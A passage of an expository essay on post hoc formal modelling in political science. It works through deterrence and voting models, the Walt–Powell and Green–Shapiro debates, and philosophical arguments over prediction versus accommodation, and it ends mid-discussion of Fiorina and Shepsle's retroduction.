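# Post hoc models: fitting theories to known outcomes when predictions cannot be tested

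## Formal models, predictions and fits to known outcomes

The author of a post hoc model builds it to yield an outcome they already know. Much of social science works this way, since wars, elections and revolutions have usually happened before anyone sets out to explain them. But a theorist who can keep adjusting a model until it matches the outcome will get a match whether or not the model is true. Critics of hypotheses about unobservable entities raised this objection in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), and philosophers still disagree about how much it proves.

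Political scientists faced the same problem in a 1999 dispute over mathematical models of war. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, wrote that a modeller can produce any conclusion he wants. Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, defended the modellers but also complained that scholars of international relations can "explain" almost any outcome after the fact. The problem is most severe for nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals, which has never happened.

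### What a formal model is

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually mathematical, from which a theorist deduces conclusions. In the study of war, most formal models are games, in which each side's result depends partly on what the other side does. The modeller specifies the players, what they may want, what each of them knows at each decision, and which outcome follows from which moves. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Walt writes that if the game represents the situation accurately and the mathematics is right, its equilibria are the only outcomes that can logically occur.

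Formal models make the steps between assumption and conclusion clear. Powell compares formal modelling to an accounting standard and gives an example. Walt had treated the cost of fighting as much the same thing as the offence-defence balance, the advantage of attacking over being attacked. In Powell's model, a state wins with probability p<sub>A</sub> if it attacks and p<sub>D</sub> if its rival attacks first, victory is worth 1, and fighting costs c either way. Attacking is then worth p<sub>A</sub> − c and being attacked is worth p<sub>D</sub> − c. The offence-defence balance, defined as the difference between them, is p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>D</sub>, so a costlier war doesn't change it. Someone who prefers another definition can use it, but has to state it.

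None of this shows that states behave as the formal models assume. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, who also defended formal work against Walt, say that logical consistency is the first test of a theory but not a sufficient one.

### A small deterrence game

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another party to leave things as they are. Theorists have modeled it as a game since at least 1959, when Daniel Ellsberg gave the lecture that RAND later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The two-player version is now so standard that Carlson and Dacey (2009) call it the traditional deterrence game in *The assassin and the donor as third players*.

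A Challenger decides whether to attack a Defender. If it holds back, nothing changes and it gets 0. If it attacks, the Defender either gives way and the Challenger gains G, or resists and the Challenger loses L in the war that follows. Some Defenders would rather fight than back down and some would not. The Challenger cannot tell which kind it faces, so it can only assign a probability, q, to resistance. Quackenbush (2010), in the survey *Deterrence theory*, defines the credibility of a threat in this way, as the opponent's estimate of the probability that the threatener prefers fighting to backing down.

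An attack brings G with probability 1 − q and costs L with probability q, so the Challenger attacks when

(1 − q)G > qL.

Adding qG to both sides gives G > q(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives

q < G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 9, the Challenger attacks only if it puts the chance of resistance below 0.1. At exactly 0.1 it is indifferent and is assumed to hold back. This rule and the Defender's rule of resisting only if it prefers fighting form an equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

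Challengers attack only when q is below 0.1, so if they judge q correctly, fewer than one attack in ten will meet resistance. This consequence for war is less obvious, and it is not one of the model's assumptions.

### How the game fits both peace and attack

A historian who knows that one state left another alone can use the game to explain why, by saying that q was at least 0.1 and the threat was therefore credible enough. If the state had attacked, the historian could use the same game to say that q was below 0.1 and the threat was not credible enough. If nobody can observe q, some value of it will always match the outcome, and the historian can find that value only by looking at the outcome first.

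In this use q is a free parameter, a quantity that the theory leaves open and the modeller sets, often to match the data. Having a free parameter is not a flaw in itself, and physics has them too. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the light and dark bands it produces in an experiment. In the deterrence game, however, the modeller can fit every outcome in the case the historian wants to explain by changing this one parameter. The parameter is also unusually hard for an outsider to determine, because it depends on what a leader thinks. Ellsberg called the estimates of payoffs and risks "subjective variables" and concluded that successful blackmail was an art, beyond the reach of logic.

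Even when every payoff is known, the modeller can still choose which equilibria to count as reasonable. Suppose a Defender would certainly rather give way than fight, and the Challenger knows it. Quackenbush explains that this game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the Challenger holds back because the Defender is committed to resisting; in the other, the Challenger attacks and the Defender gives way. The same payoffs therefore allow opposite outcomes. Many game theorists reject the peaceful equilibrium because it rests on a threat the Defender would not want to carry out. Walt points out that a model's empirical implications can depend on such decisions, so a modeller who already knows the outcome could choose the rule that produces it.

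### Prediction, retrodiction and accommodation

A modeller who knows that state A did not attack state B in 1980 might set q at 0.3 for that reason. The model's match with the events of 1980 would then be an accommodation, which is agreement between a theory and data that its author built it to fit.

She then studies A's dealings with another neighbour, concludes from troop deployments and treaties that q is only 0.02 in that case, and deduces that A will attack next year. This deduction is a prediction because nobody knew it to be true when she built the theory. Game theorists use the word more loosely, calling an equilibrium a prediction even when the events it describes are centuries old. That usage is harmless within a model but confusing in an argument about evidence.

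Next she applies the game to a crisis of 1935. Anything it implies about that crisis is a retrodiction, a consequence about past events, whether or not she used those events to build the game. If she set q for 1935 from diplomatic records without considering how the crisis ended, then the ending is use-novel evidence, meaning that it played no part in building the theory, even though every historian already knew it. The standard example is Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had long known that it departed slightly from what Newton's theory implied, and the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that Einstein did not use this behaviour to construct general relativity.

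Readers cannot always tell which of these a published model provides. Carlson and Dacey add a third player, an Assassin, to the traditional game and report that the extended game can account for the killings of Anwar Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin. Those are retrodictions, since Sadat died in 1981 and Rabin in 1995. Whether they are also accommodations depends on how much the two deaths guided the choice of assumptions, which even an author may not know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist who knows of a result may unconsciously tailor a theory to it.

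### Origin, fit and support

People who argue about post hoc models often confuse where a theory came from, how well it fits, and how strongly the fit supports it. Powell does not know where deep insights come from, and thinks models help to discipline ideas whatever their source. A case study, a hunch or a known outcome might equally suggest that Challengers weigh G against L.

Assessing a theory's fit means comparing it with the record. The game matches a peaceful case perfectly whether q is 0.3 or 0.9.

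An outcome supports a theory only if the theory makes it more probable than a rival theory does. Suppose that before looking at the case, the modeller treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With G = 1 and L = 9, the game then gives peace a probability of 0.9. A much cruder theory, in which states attack at random one time in ten and never consider resistance, gives the same probability, so one peaceful case favours neither theory. Setting q to 0.3 afterwards makes the game's fit look better, because peace now follows with certainty, but the modeller has learned nothing new about whether states reason this way.

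Philosophers disagree about whether the way a theory was arrived at affects how strongly the evidence supports it. If one scholar takes q = 0.3 from the archives and another fits it to the outcome, they have the same theory and the same fit. It is an open question whether the archive scholar has better evidence or has only presented more of it.

### What would make the game testable

One remedy is to measure q, or G and L, without looking at the outcome. If diplomatic records put q at 0.3 and L at nine times G, the game rules out an attack, and an attack would count against it. Quackenbush describes tests that do this. They estimate the probability of victory from relative power, and how much each state values an outcome from the similarity of the two states' alliances, then compare the predicted equilibrium with what the states did. He says the record of militarised disputes generally supports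 the theory he favours. The measures are rough, though, and Walt doubts that quantities such as risk and utility can be measured at all across hundreds of pairs of states going back to 1815.

Case studies can have the same problem. *War and Reason* (1992), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, uses a game to explain why France gave way to Britain in the Fashoda crisis of 1898. In their model, France would give way only if it preferred retreat to war. Walt objected that their only independent evidence of French preferences was the foreign minister's statement that "war is preferable to national dishonor". He grants that the minister was probably bluffing. But anyone who infers the bluff from the retreat has used the outcome to work out France's preference, so the outcome cannot also test whether that preference was correctly identified.

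The other remedy is to study how the number of attacks changes across many cases, without measuring q in any one of them. A result that describes how an outcome changes when one condition changes is called a comparative static. If L rises from 9 to 99 while G stays at 1, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a hundred opportunities should produce about ten attacks when L is 9 and about one when L is 99. The crude theory of random attack implies ten at both values, so enough cases would distinguish the two theories.

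This works only if q stays fixed when L changes, and it may not. A more destructive war is usually worse for the Defender too, which makes resistance less likely. Suppose q falls from 0.2 to 0.005 as L rises from 9 to 99. The Challenger holds back at first, because 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.1, but attacks after the change, because 0.005 is below the new threshold of 0.01. The prospect of a more destructive war has then made attacking more attractive. A modeller who has not said beforehand how q depends on L can claim that the model predicts either result.

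Deterrence theorists disagree about whether nuclear weapons make deterrence stable. One school holds that they do, because nuclear war would be so destructive. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, whose perfect deterrence theory counts a threat as credible only if the threatener would want to carry it out, find that beyond a certain point additional destruction makes no difference. Quackenbush goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons would be destabilising if war really were the worst outcome for everyone, worse than surrender.

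### One outcome and no second case

Both remedies have too little data to work with for nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the historian Francis Gavin, in *A History of Things That Didn't Happen* (2021), describes the subject as largely a history of things that have not happened. The only outcome to explain is the long absence of such a war. Everyone who has modeled it knew that outcome, at least up to the day of writing, and had no nuclear war between armed rivals to compare it with.

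In the game, the absence of war is consistent with many values of q, G and L. If L is 9,999 times G, the threshold is one in ten thousand, and a Challenger who sees even that small a chance of resistance does not attack. The larger the loss a modeller assumes, the wider the range of q that can account for peace. A small G can also account for it, since a Challenger with little to gain has little reason to attack. Nor does the absence of war imply the absence of attack, because Challengers may have pressed their demands and Defenders given way.

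Independent measurement is hard because states have reason to claim that they would fight whether or not they mean it. The comparative static is even harder to test, because the rate of nuclear war between armed rivals has been zero at every level of L. Counting by years, pairs of states or crises adds observations, but the outcome is the same in all of them. What such a run of zeros can establish is a separate statistical question.

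Researchers are still producing new models. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, for instance, models a crisis in which neither of two states would choose to start a nuclear war, but conventional fighting could lead to one. Yet Gavin reports in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* that more than one prominent scholar told him we already know all we need to know about how nuclear deterrence works, and so about why there has been no thermonuclear war. The absence of war cannot by itself justify that confidence, because it is consistent with theories that make different predictions about whether a still more destructive arsenal would raise, lower or not change the likelihood of the next attack.

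## The case that a model fitted to a known outcome proves little

The long absence of nuclear war is a single fact that modellers can derive in many ways. In *La política explicada por la teoría de la elección racional* (1994), an article that accompanied their book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that political scientists who study elections and legislatures had ended up in a similar position, despite having plenty of data. Rational choice theory explains politics as the result of people pursuing their goals as efficiently as they can. Green and Shapiro objected that its theorists kept building models to match facts everyone already knew and then treated the match as a success. They did not object to mathematics or claim that people are irrational.

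### How a modeller reaches a known fact

Rationality alone implies very little about what anyone will do. In its "thin" form, it means only that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently, whatever those goals are. The modeller has to decide whether people want wealth, power or moral satisfaction, and whether they care how others fare. The modeller also decides what people know, how they feel about risk, how much they discount the future and whether they anticipate other people's moves. Green and Shapiro suspected that some combination of these assumptions could fit any behaviour.

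A modeller who allows three options for each of five assumptions has 243 models to choose from. If each has a 2 per cent chance of yielding the known fact by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is about 99 per cent, and readers of the published article see only the one that worked.

The freedom to choose assumptions also lets modelers reach opposite predictions. Some rational choice models imply that two competing parties will adopt identical platforms, and others that the platforms will differ. Some imply that protest movements will fail because each supporter leaves the effort to others, and others that people will find solidarity rewarding enough to take part. In security studies, Walt contrasts a model by James Morrow, in which war cannot occur without some uncertainty, with one by Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare, in which misperception is neither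 necessary nor sufficient for mutual deterrence to fail. Different assumptions may properly lead to different conclusions, but if researchers choose between them only after the outcome is known, they can always find a rational choice model that fits.

Some theorists defend working backwards from a fact to assumptions that would produce it, a method they call retroduction. Green and Shapiro argue that this shows only that the assumptions might be true. For example, many theorists hold that citizens know little about politics because one vote is so unlikely to matter that studying the candidates isn't worth the time. That is plausible, but so are other explanations, and voters' ignorance can't be used to choose between them because it prompted them all. Green and Shapiro accept that theorists should revise their models when new evidence comes in, but complain that they then rarely test the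 revised model on some other fact, and even more rarely compare it with a serious rival.

### What a duty to vote explains

Voting takes time, and one vote almost never decides a large election, so people who cared only about the result would mostly stay at home. Millions of them vote. The economist Gintis calls this anomaly the centrepiece of Green and Shapiro's critique. The best-known repair comes from William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, who in 1968 wrote the value of voting as

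pB − C + D.

Here p is the chance that the vote decides the election, B is what the voter gains if her candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty as a citizen. She votes if the total is above zero.

*Just How Much Your Vote Matters* (The Dish, 2009) quotes an estimate that p was about one in 10 million in Colorado and the other states where a vote was most likely to decide the 2008 US presidential election. The national average was one in 60 million. Suppose a Colorado voter values victory at $10,000 and voting costs her $10. Then pB is $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent. Without D, voting leaves her $9.999 worse off, and she would have to value victory at more than $100 million for voting to be worthwhile. If D is $10, the total rises to a tenth of a cent above zero and she votes.

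This explanation depends almost entirely on D, and the only evidence for D's size is that she voted. If she had stayed at home, the modeller could have set D at $5. D is a free parameter, like the Challenger's estimate of resistance in the deterrence game.

Other changes to the model would also fit the fact that she votes. Suppose she cares about her fellow citizens and values the benefit of the better candidate to each of 300 million people at $1. B is then $300 million and pB is $30, which covers the cost of voting without any sense of duty. Or suppose B is still $10,000 but she mistakenly thinks her vote has one chance in 500 of being decisive. Then pB is $20, which is also enough for her to vote. We can't infer from her vote whether she is dutiful, generous or mistaken.

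Her behaviour elsewhere might show which explanation is right. If she votes from duty and D stays at $10, the odds hardly matter, since pB is a fraction of a cent in both Colorado and the average state. If she votes from generosity, pB falls from $30 in Colorado to $5 in the average state, so she would vote in the first and stay at home in the second. If she is mistaken about the odds, telling her the true ones should keep her at home. Turnout is higher in close elections, which a fixed sense of duty does not explain. A modeller can make the duty account fit again by assuming that close campaigns strengthen people's sense of duty, but this adds another assumption chosen to match a known fact.

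Bernard Grofman, a defender of rational choice, argued that whatever trouble the theory has explaining why people vote at all, it correctly predicts that fewer will vote in bad weather. Green and Shapiro welcome tests that compare behaviour under different conditions, but they deny that this one explains why people vote. People may respond when voting becomes harder even if it was never worth the effort. Almost any theory in which voters dislike going out in bad weather makes the same prediction. Green and Shapiro add that some writers assume rain reduces turnout because this fits economic logic, without checking whether it does.

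In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, a short commentary on the 1968 article of the same name, Ordeshook (2006) recalled that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond to how competitive an election is. He admitted that their data on this were weak, and that adding D raised the question of whether they had made voting rational by definition. He replied that nobody accuses an economist of circular reasoning for saying that people enter restaurants because they are hungry, and he saw no more reason to object to a private satisfaction in voting.

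The comparison is fair up to a point, because a private motive can be a good explanation. But we can learn that someone is hungry without watching her enter the restaurant, by asking when she last ate, and hunger also explains much else that she does. A sense of duty could be as good an explanation. If people's answers to a March survey about duty predicted which of them voted in November, after allowing for their interest in the result, D would have passed a test that it could have failed.

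### Failed predictions and false facts

Theorists can use the same freedom after a prediction has failed. Green and Shapiro describe an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which two people could divide $14 if they agreed on a split. Otherwise, the first player got $12 and the second got nothing. Agreement therefore added $2, and the standard bargaining solution splits that gain equally, giving the first player $13 and the second $1. When a coin toss decided who played which part, every pair split the money evenly, so the first player accepted $7 when he could have had $12 by refusing to deal.

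This looks like a clear failure, since the theory implied that the first player should never accept less than $12. Green and Shapiro list explanations that would spare the theory. Perhaps the sum was too small to outweigh a taste for fairness, or the first player feared retaliation, or the players misunderstood the game, or they would have bargained harder with practice. Any of these could be true, and an experimenter could investigate each one, for instance by raising the stakes. A theorist who stops after naming one has protected the theory without learning why the result occurred.

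A model can also fit a supposed fact that turns out to be false. In 1992, Richard McKelvey and Raymond Riezman set out to explain why incumbent legislators usually win re-election by wide margins and why legislatures give privileges to their longest-serving members. In their model, senior members have an advantage in the first round of legislative voting, which gives each district a reason to re-elect its incumbent. In equilibrium, the legislators adopt a seniority system and the voters unanimously re-elect all of them.

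Green and Shapiro reply that neither fact holds in general. Re-election rates differ greatly among American senators and representatives, and the seniority system in Congress has been stronger in some periods than in others. The explanation also depends on seniority helping members to win elections, and statistical studies had found no evidence that it does. This case is less damaging than the turnout example in one respect, because the model had a definite implication and the evidence went against it. But if nobody had checked the evidence, the derivation would have been just as valid and the fit just as good.

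In a 1993 essay quoted by the critics Green and Shapiro, Ordeshook himself conceded that a sufficiently complex model can make almost any reasonable outcome an equilibrium. He thought that adjusting the assumptions until the predictions agree with the data was little more than an elaborate form of the curve-fitting that political scientists look down on.

### Many equilibria from one set of assumptions

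Even after fixing every assumption, the modeller may have more than one equilibrium to choose from, as in the deterrence game. Repeated games can have far more.

Suppose two neighbouring states decide each year whether to raid each other. If neither raids, each gets a payoff of 3. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. When they play only once, raiding is better whatever the neighbour does, so both raid. Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each state values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that each keeps the peace as long as the other does, and that after any raid both raid for ever.

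Keeping the peace is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the states can keep the peace if δ is at least 0.5.

If δ is 0.9, permanent peace is an equilibrium. So is permanent raiding, because a state whose neighbour always raids only loses by holding back. In a third equilibrium, both states raid every tenth year and keep the peace in between, and any raid out of turn leads to permanent raiding. A historian can therefore fit the model to two states that fought one year in ten, or to two that never fought, by choosing a different equilibrium and keeping the same payoffs.

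Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because many knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any achievable set of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of a repeated game, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the theorem in 1986 to games in which players lack information about each other. Discarding equilibria that rest on threats that aren't credible doesn't rule out permanent raiding, because each state wants to raid once both expect the raiding to continue forever.

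Published models of conflict can have the same problem. Walt describes one by Harrison Wagner in which a strong defender always retaliates against a first challenge, which makes a second less likely. Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium of the same model, in which no defender retaliates and the second challenge always comes. Some theorists choose between equilibria by appealing to culture, institutions or shared expectations. Walt objects that these outside factors then explain the outcome, while the game only provides a framework for the story.

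A model with multiple equilibria can still rule out some outcomes. In the raiding game, no equilibrium has one state submitting to a raid every year without ever raiding back, since that state could do better by fighting. A historian who found such a pair of states would have evidence against the model, or at least against its payoffs. But the game cannot explain why two states kept the peace, because it would have accounted equally well for their fighting.

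### Facts that had no chance of refuting the model

Karl Popper made this complaint about much larger theories. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he recalled that the admirers of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler found confirmation wherever they looked. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. The astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found that Einstein was wrong.

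Green and Shapiro liken rational choice to the old Marxist debate about profits. Marxists who were convinced on theoretical grounds that the rate of profit must fall under capitalism, but could not find the fall in the data, spent decades looking for temporary forces that might be hiding it.

Popper's complaint applies better to rational choice as a whole than to any single model. Once a modeller has fixed D at $10 for a voter, the model rules out her staying at home when voting costs $8. But if the modeller may change D after learning that she stayed at home, rational choice can be made to fit that outcome too.

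The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in *Understanding Scientific Reasoning* (1984) that if a scientist uses known facts to construct a model, those facts had no chance of refuting it, so their agreement with the model is no reason to think it true. In the voting example, a modeller who sets D after seeing what the voter did will match her behaviour whatever she did and whatever her motive. The probability of a match is 1 whether the duty theory is true or false, so the match is not evidence for either possibility.

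This argument covers only the facts that went into the model. A value of D taken from one election could still fail to match the next, and a match there would count as evidence for the model. Giere's reasoning also relies on the modeller's procedure, and the philosopher Colin Howson objected that whether a fact agrees with a finished hypothesis does not depend on how anyone arrived at the hypothesis. Even so, Giere identifies what is wrong with treating a single adjusted fit as a test, since a reader who knew that the modeller would keep adjusting the model until it matched could have predicted the match before seeing any data.

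### How often modellers test their models

If the remedy is to test a model on something other than the outcome it was fitted to, it matters how often researchers do this. Walt counted the articles in four journals between 1989 and 1998 that contained a formal model, and how many of those also offered systematic evidence.

| Journal | Formal articles | With systematic evidence | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
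| *World Politics* | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | 37 | 13 | 24 |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| *International Organization* | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| All four | 89 | 35 | 54 |

About 60 per cent of the articles relied on deduction and illustrative anecdotes. The share was higher among the 94 formal manuscripts that the *American Political Science Review* received in the year to August 1997, only 25 of which contained systematic evidence. Walt concluded that testing was not a central part of formal work in security studies.

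Powell drew the opposite conclusion from the same 40 per cent of tested articles. He pointed out that research often develops through a series of models, and that the early ones may be worth publishing before anyone has tested them, since other scholars may do so later. Walt had criticised James Fearon for not directly testing the logic of his theory that leaders suffer politically at home for backing down in a crisis, but Powell could cite several studies that were already testing the theory. Two of the most influential informal works in the field, Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* and Robert Jervis's article on cooperation under the security dilemma, contain no systematic tests either.

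Powell is right that a theory may have been tested even if a particular article does not test it. Walt also did not count the informal articles in the same journals, and informal scholars may have tested their claims no more often than formal ones. But neither point settles the question about post hoc models, because Walt would count an article as tested even if its large statistical analysis used the same data that suggested its assumptions.

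The tests may also be weak. Green and Shapiro cite Mathew McCubbins's study of the American federal budget from 1929 to 1988, which reported strong support for a model in which deficits grow when different parties control the two houses of Congress. This happened only twice in those sixty years, at the end of Herbert Hoover's presidency and under Ronald Reagan, and both times there were other obvious reasons for large deficits. In other studies, theorists compared their models with hypotheses nobody believed, such as that people vote at random. Green and Shapiro wrote that outperforming such a hypothesis reveals little about how good a model is.

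### Whether the critics ask too much

Defenders of rational choice replied that hardly any theory could meet these demands. Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, granted that theorists had paid too little attention to evidence, but thought the charge of post hoc theorising mostly failed, given how people build formal models. Thin rationality has almost no content, so anyone studying a real situation has to specify people's goals, information and attitudes to risk. If the resulting model conflicts with the best evidence, the modeller should conclude that they misdescribed the situation and try again. One failed explanation is no reason to abandon the assumption that people are rational.

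Natural scientists behave in much the same way. The philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined astronomers who see a planet stray from the path that Newton's theory predicts. They keep the theory and suggest that an unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. If they cannot find the unseen planet, they suggest that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. Green and Shapiro accept this as a description of science, but they reply that Newton's theory had already explained so much that scientists had strong reason to keep it, whereas rational choice theory had no comparable record in politics. Lakatos also held that scientists should prefer a new theory only if it accounts for what the old one explained and leads to the discovery of new facts.

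Johnson's reply is a good defence of revising models, but a weaker defence of treating a fit as evidence. If a failed model counts only against the details the modeller added, and never against the assumption of rationality, then a successful model cannot count for that assumption either. A theorist may treat rationality as a starting point that no single case can refute, but then cannot cite single cases as proof of it.

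Johnson also argued that theories can be judged only against their rivals, and that Green and Shapiro offered no rival of comparable scope. Green and Shapiro had suggested particular explanations based on norms, culture, psychology and institutions, and doubted that one theory could cover everything from riots to committee votes. Johnson thought these alternatives were too poorly founded to serve as a benchmark. Other defenders objected that, by Green and Shapiro's standards, almost nobody in political science had made an empirical contribution. That may well be true, but it would be a reason to think less of the other theories and would not add to the thin evidence for a $10 sense of duty.

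Informal theories are at least as easy as formal models to adjust to fit a known outcome, and the adjustment is often harder to detect. Powell takes an example from John Mearsheimer, a leading member of the realist school, which explains international politics by the competition of states for power and security. Mearsheimer derived from five assumptions that states try to maximise their relative power, but he acknowledged in a footnote that some realists think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance. If both claims follow from realism, a realist can explain both a state that expands and one that holds back. If only one does, someone has added an unstated assumption. In the voting model, the added assumption is at least visible as D, so a critic can ask how large it is and what else it implies.

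In a more recent reply, *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen (2025) defends looking at the data first. Chen models the researcher's choice between theorising before and after seeing the results. Theorising first brings a benefit Chen calls "Darwinian Learning", while examining the data first brings "Statistical Learning". Chen argues that for many economic questions Statistical Learning now usually outweighs Darwinian Learning, because economic theory is mature and datasets are enormous. Scholars of nuclear war have neither advantage, since their theories still conflict on basic questions and their data contain no nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals.

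## The case that the order of theory and data does not matter

Chen's defence of looking at the data first is a recent contribution to an old argument. In the 1840s William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill wrote that such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them so much weight. Philosophers who side with Mill hold that the relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever came first. If they are right, nobody can dismiss a model of the long nuclear peace merely because it was written after the events it explains.

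### Why predictions seem stronger

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and tried to explain why so many people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge, while someone who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may have no reason except the fit. The hypothesis proposed in advance is then better supported because of the extra reason, so a mere guess gets no added support from being made before the data are seen.

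Suppose one scholar has grounds, before looking at a set of crises, for giving a theory of deterrence a probability of 0.3. Another scholar builds a different theory to fit the same crises, and this theory would deserve a probability of only 0.03 without that evidence. Each theory makes the crises ten times as probable as they would be if it were false. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the first theory to about 0.81 and the second to about 0.24. Readers would be right to trust the first theory more, but only because it was more probable before the crises were considered. If the first scholar had only been guessing, and the theory had also started at 0.03, it too would have ended at 0.24, despite being proposed before anyone looked at the crises.

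The philosopher Jarrett Leplin made a related objection to giving evidence more or less weight depending on how a theorist used it. He could not see how a theorist's hopes, knowledge or intentions could affect the standing of the theory. If they did, two people who reached the same theory by different routes would have to believe it to different degrees, even after telling each other everything they knew.

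Readers seldom know everything the theorist knew, so the order of theory and data can still be a useful clue. Patrick Maher's example of someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses suggests that successful predictions can be evidence of a reliable method. A follower of Keynes can accept this evidence as background knowledge.

### Estimating the tickets in an urn

Colin Howson rejected Giere's argument that facts used to build a model cannot support it, and he offered a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. A statistician draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times, then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the draws.

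Say that 620 of 1,000 draws are black. The estimate is 0.62, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015.

The statistician therefore proposes that the true share lies within about 0.03 of 0.62. She built this hypothesis entirely from the draws and would have named another number if they had come out differently. By ordinary statistical standards the draws still support it very well. Compared with a share of one half, a share of 0.62 makes the observed draws more probable by a factor of

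(0.62/0.5)<sup>620</sup> × (0.38/0.5)<sup>380</sup>,

or about four trillion. A bystander who had guessed 0.62 before the first draw would calculate exactly the same factor.

The example shows where Giere's argument goes too far. The statistician was bound to end up with some number that matched the draws, but the draws could have favoured 0.3 instead of 0.62. Anyone who believed in 0.62 would then have had to give it up.

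Howson's conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody in the story questions: each draw has two possible results, and the chance of black is the same every time, whatever came before. Only the share of black tickets is unknown. If the person drawing can see the tickets and prefers black ones, 620 black draws are little evidence of what the urn contains. The record of draws would reveal some faults, such as poor mixing that produced long runs of black. But someone who peeked and chose black at random 62 per cent of the time would leave the same kind of record as someone drawing honestly from an urn in which 62 per cent of the tickets are black, so the statistician has to know from another source how the draws were made.

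A modeller who sets a voter's sense of duty at $10 because she voted reasons like the statistician but lacks the statistician's background knowledge. If we already knew that people vote from duty, her vote would be good evidence that her sense of duty outweighs the cost of voting. But the critics dispute whether people vote from duty, and the modeller assumes that they do.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

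Many defenders of Mill's position state it in terms of Bayesian probability, in which evidence e supports a hypothesis h if h is more probable given e than it was before. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this definition has an awkward consequence for facts that everyone already knows. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

If e is already certain, then P(e) is 1, and P(e | h) is also 1, because supposing h does not make anyone doubt a fact they are sure of. The right-hand side is then P(h), so taking account of e leaves the probability of h unchanged, and e cannot support any theory. By this reasoning, even Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It would leave Bayesians with an even stricter conclusion than Giere's, since it denies support from every known fact, including those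 the theorist never used.

Howson proposed in 1984 that we assign probabilities as if we did not know the old fact e, then see how much e changes the probability of the theory h. Suppose that without e we would give h a probability of 0.2, and would expect e with probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.3 if it is false. The probability of e is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42, and the probability of h given e is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, more than double its probability without e.

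Pretending not to know the result is easy with the urn, because the background model supplies a probability for every possible sequence of draws. It is much harder with the nuclear peace. Suppose a theory of deterrence, h, again has a prior probability of 0.2, and peace had a 0.9 chance if h is true. A historian who thinks peace would have had a 0.3 chance without deterrence will raise the probability of h to 0.43. A colleague who thinks leaders had many other reasons to avoid nuclear war, and puts that chance at 0.9, will leave it at 0.2. Both have always known the outcome, and neither can rerun history to check their estimate.

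### Starting from a regularity

Political scientists have made a similar defence of working backwards. In the 1970s several theorists proved that majority voting almost never has a stable outcome, because for nearly any proposal there is another that some majority prefers. Some colleagues feared that if any outcome was possible, there could be no science of politics. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, replied that theorists expected too much of equilibrium.

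One of Fiorina and Shepsle's examples has four voters and five options. Four of the options beat one another in a circle, each by three votes to one. The fifth ties with all the others, so nothing can defeat it and it is the only stable outcome. But it cannot defeat anything either, so the group will settle on it only if it was already the status quo. A theorist who knows everyone's preferences and has found the equilibrium still cannot predict the group's choice without knowing the status quo. Fiorina and Shepsle concluded that the only way to tell whether the conditions for an equilibrium hold is to look at the world.

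Fiorina and Shepsle recommended retroduction, in which a theorist starts from an observed regularity and asks what kind of world would lead us to expect it. One of their examples is the steady growth of modern governments. A theorist might answer that officials seek larger budgets, that richer voters want more public services, or that wars raise taxes, which never fully come down. They wanted several answers, each a model that implies the regularity. They also thought a theory counted as scientific only if competent scholars could agree on what data would contradict it.

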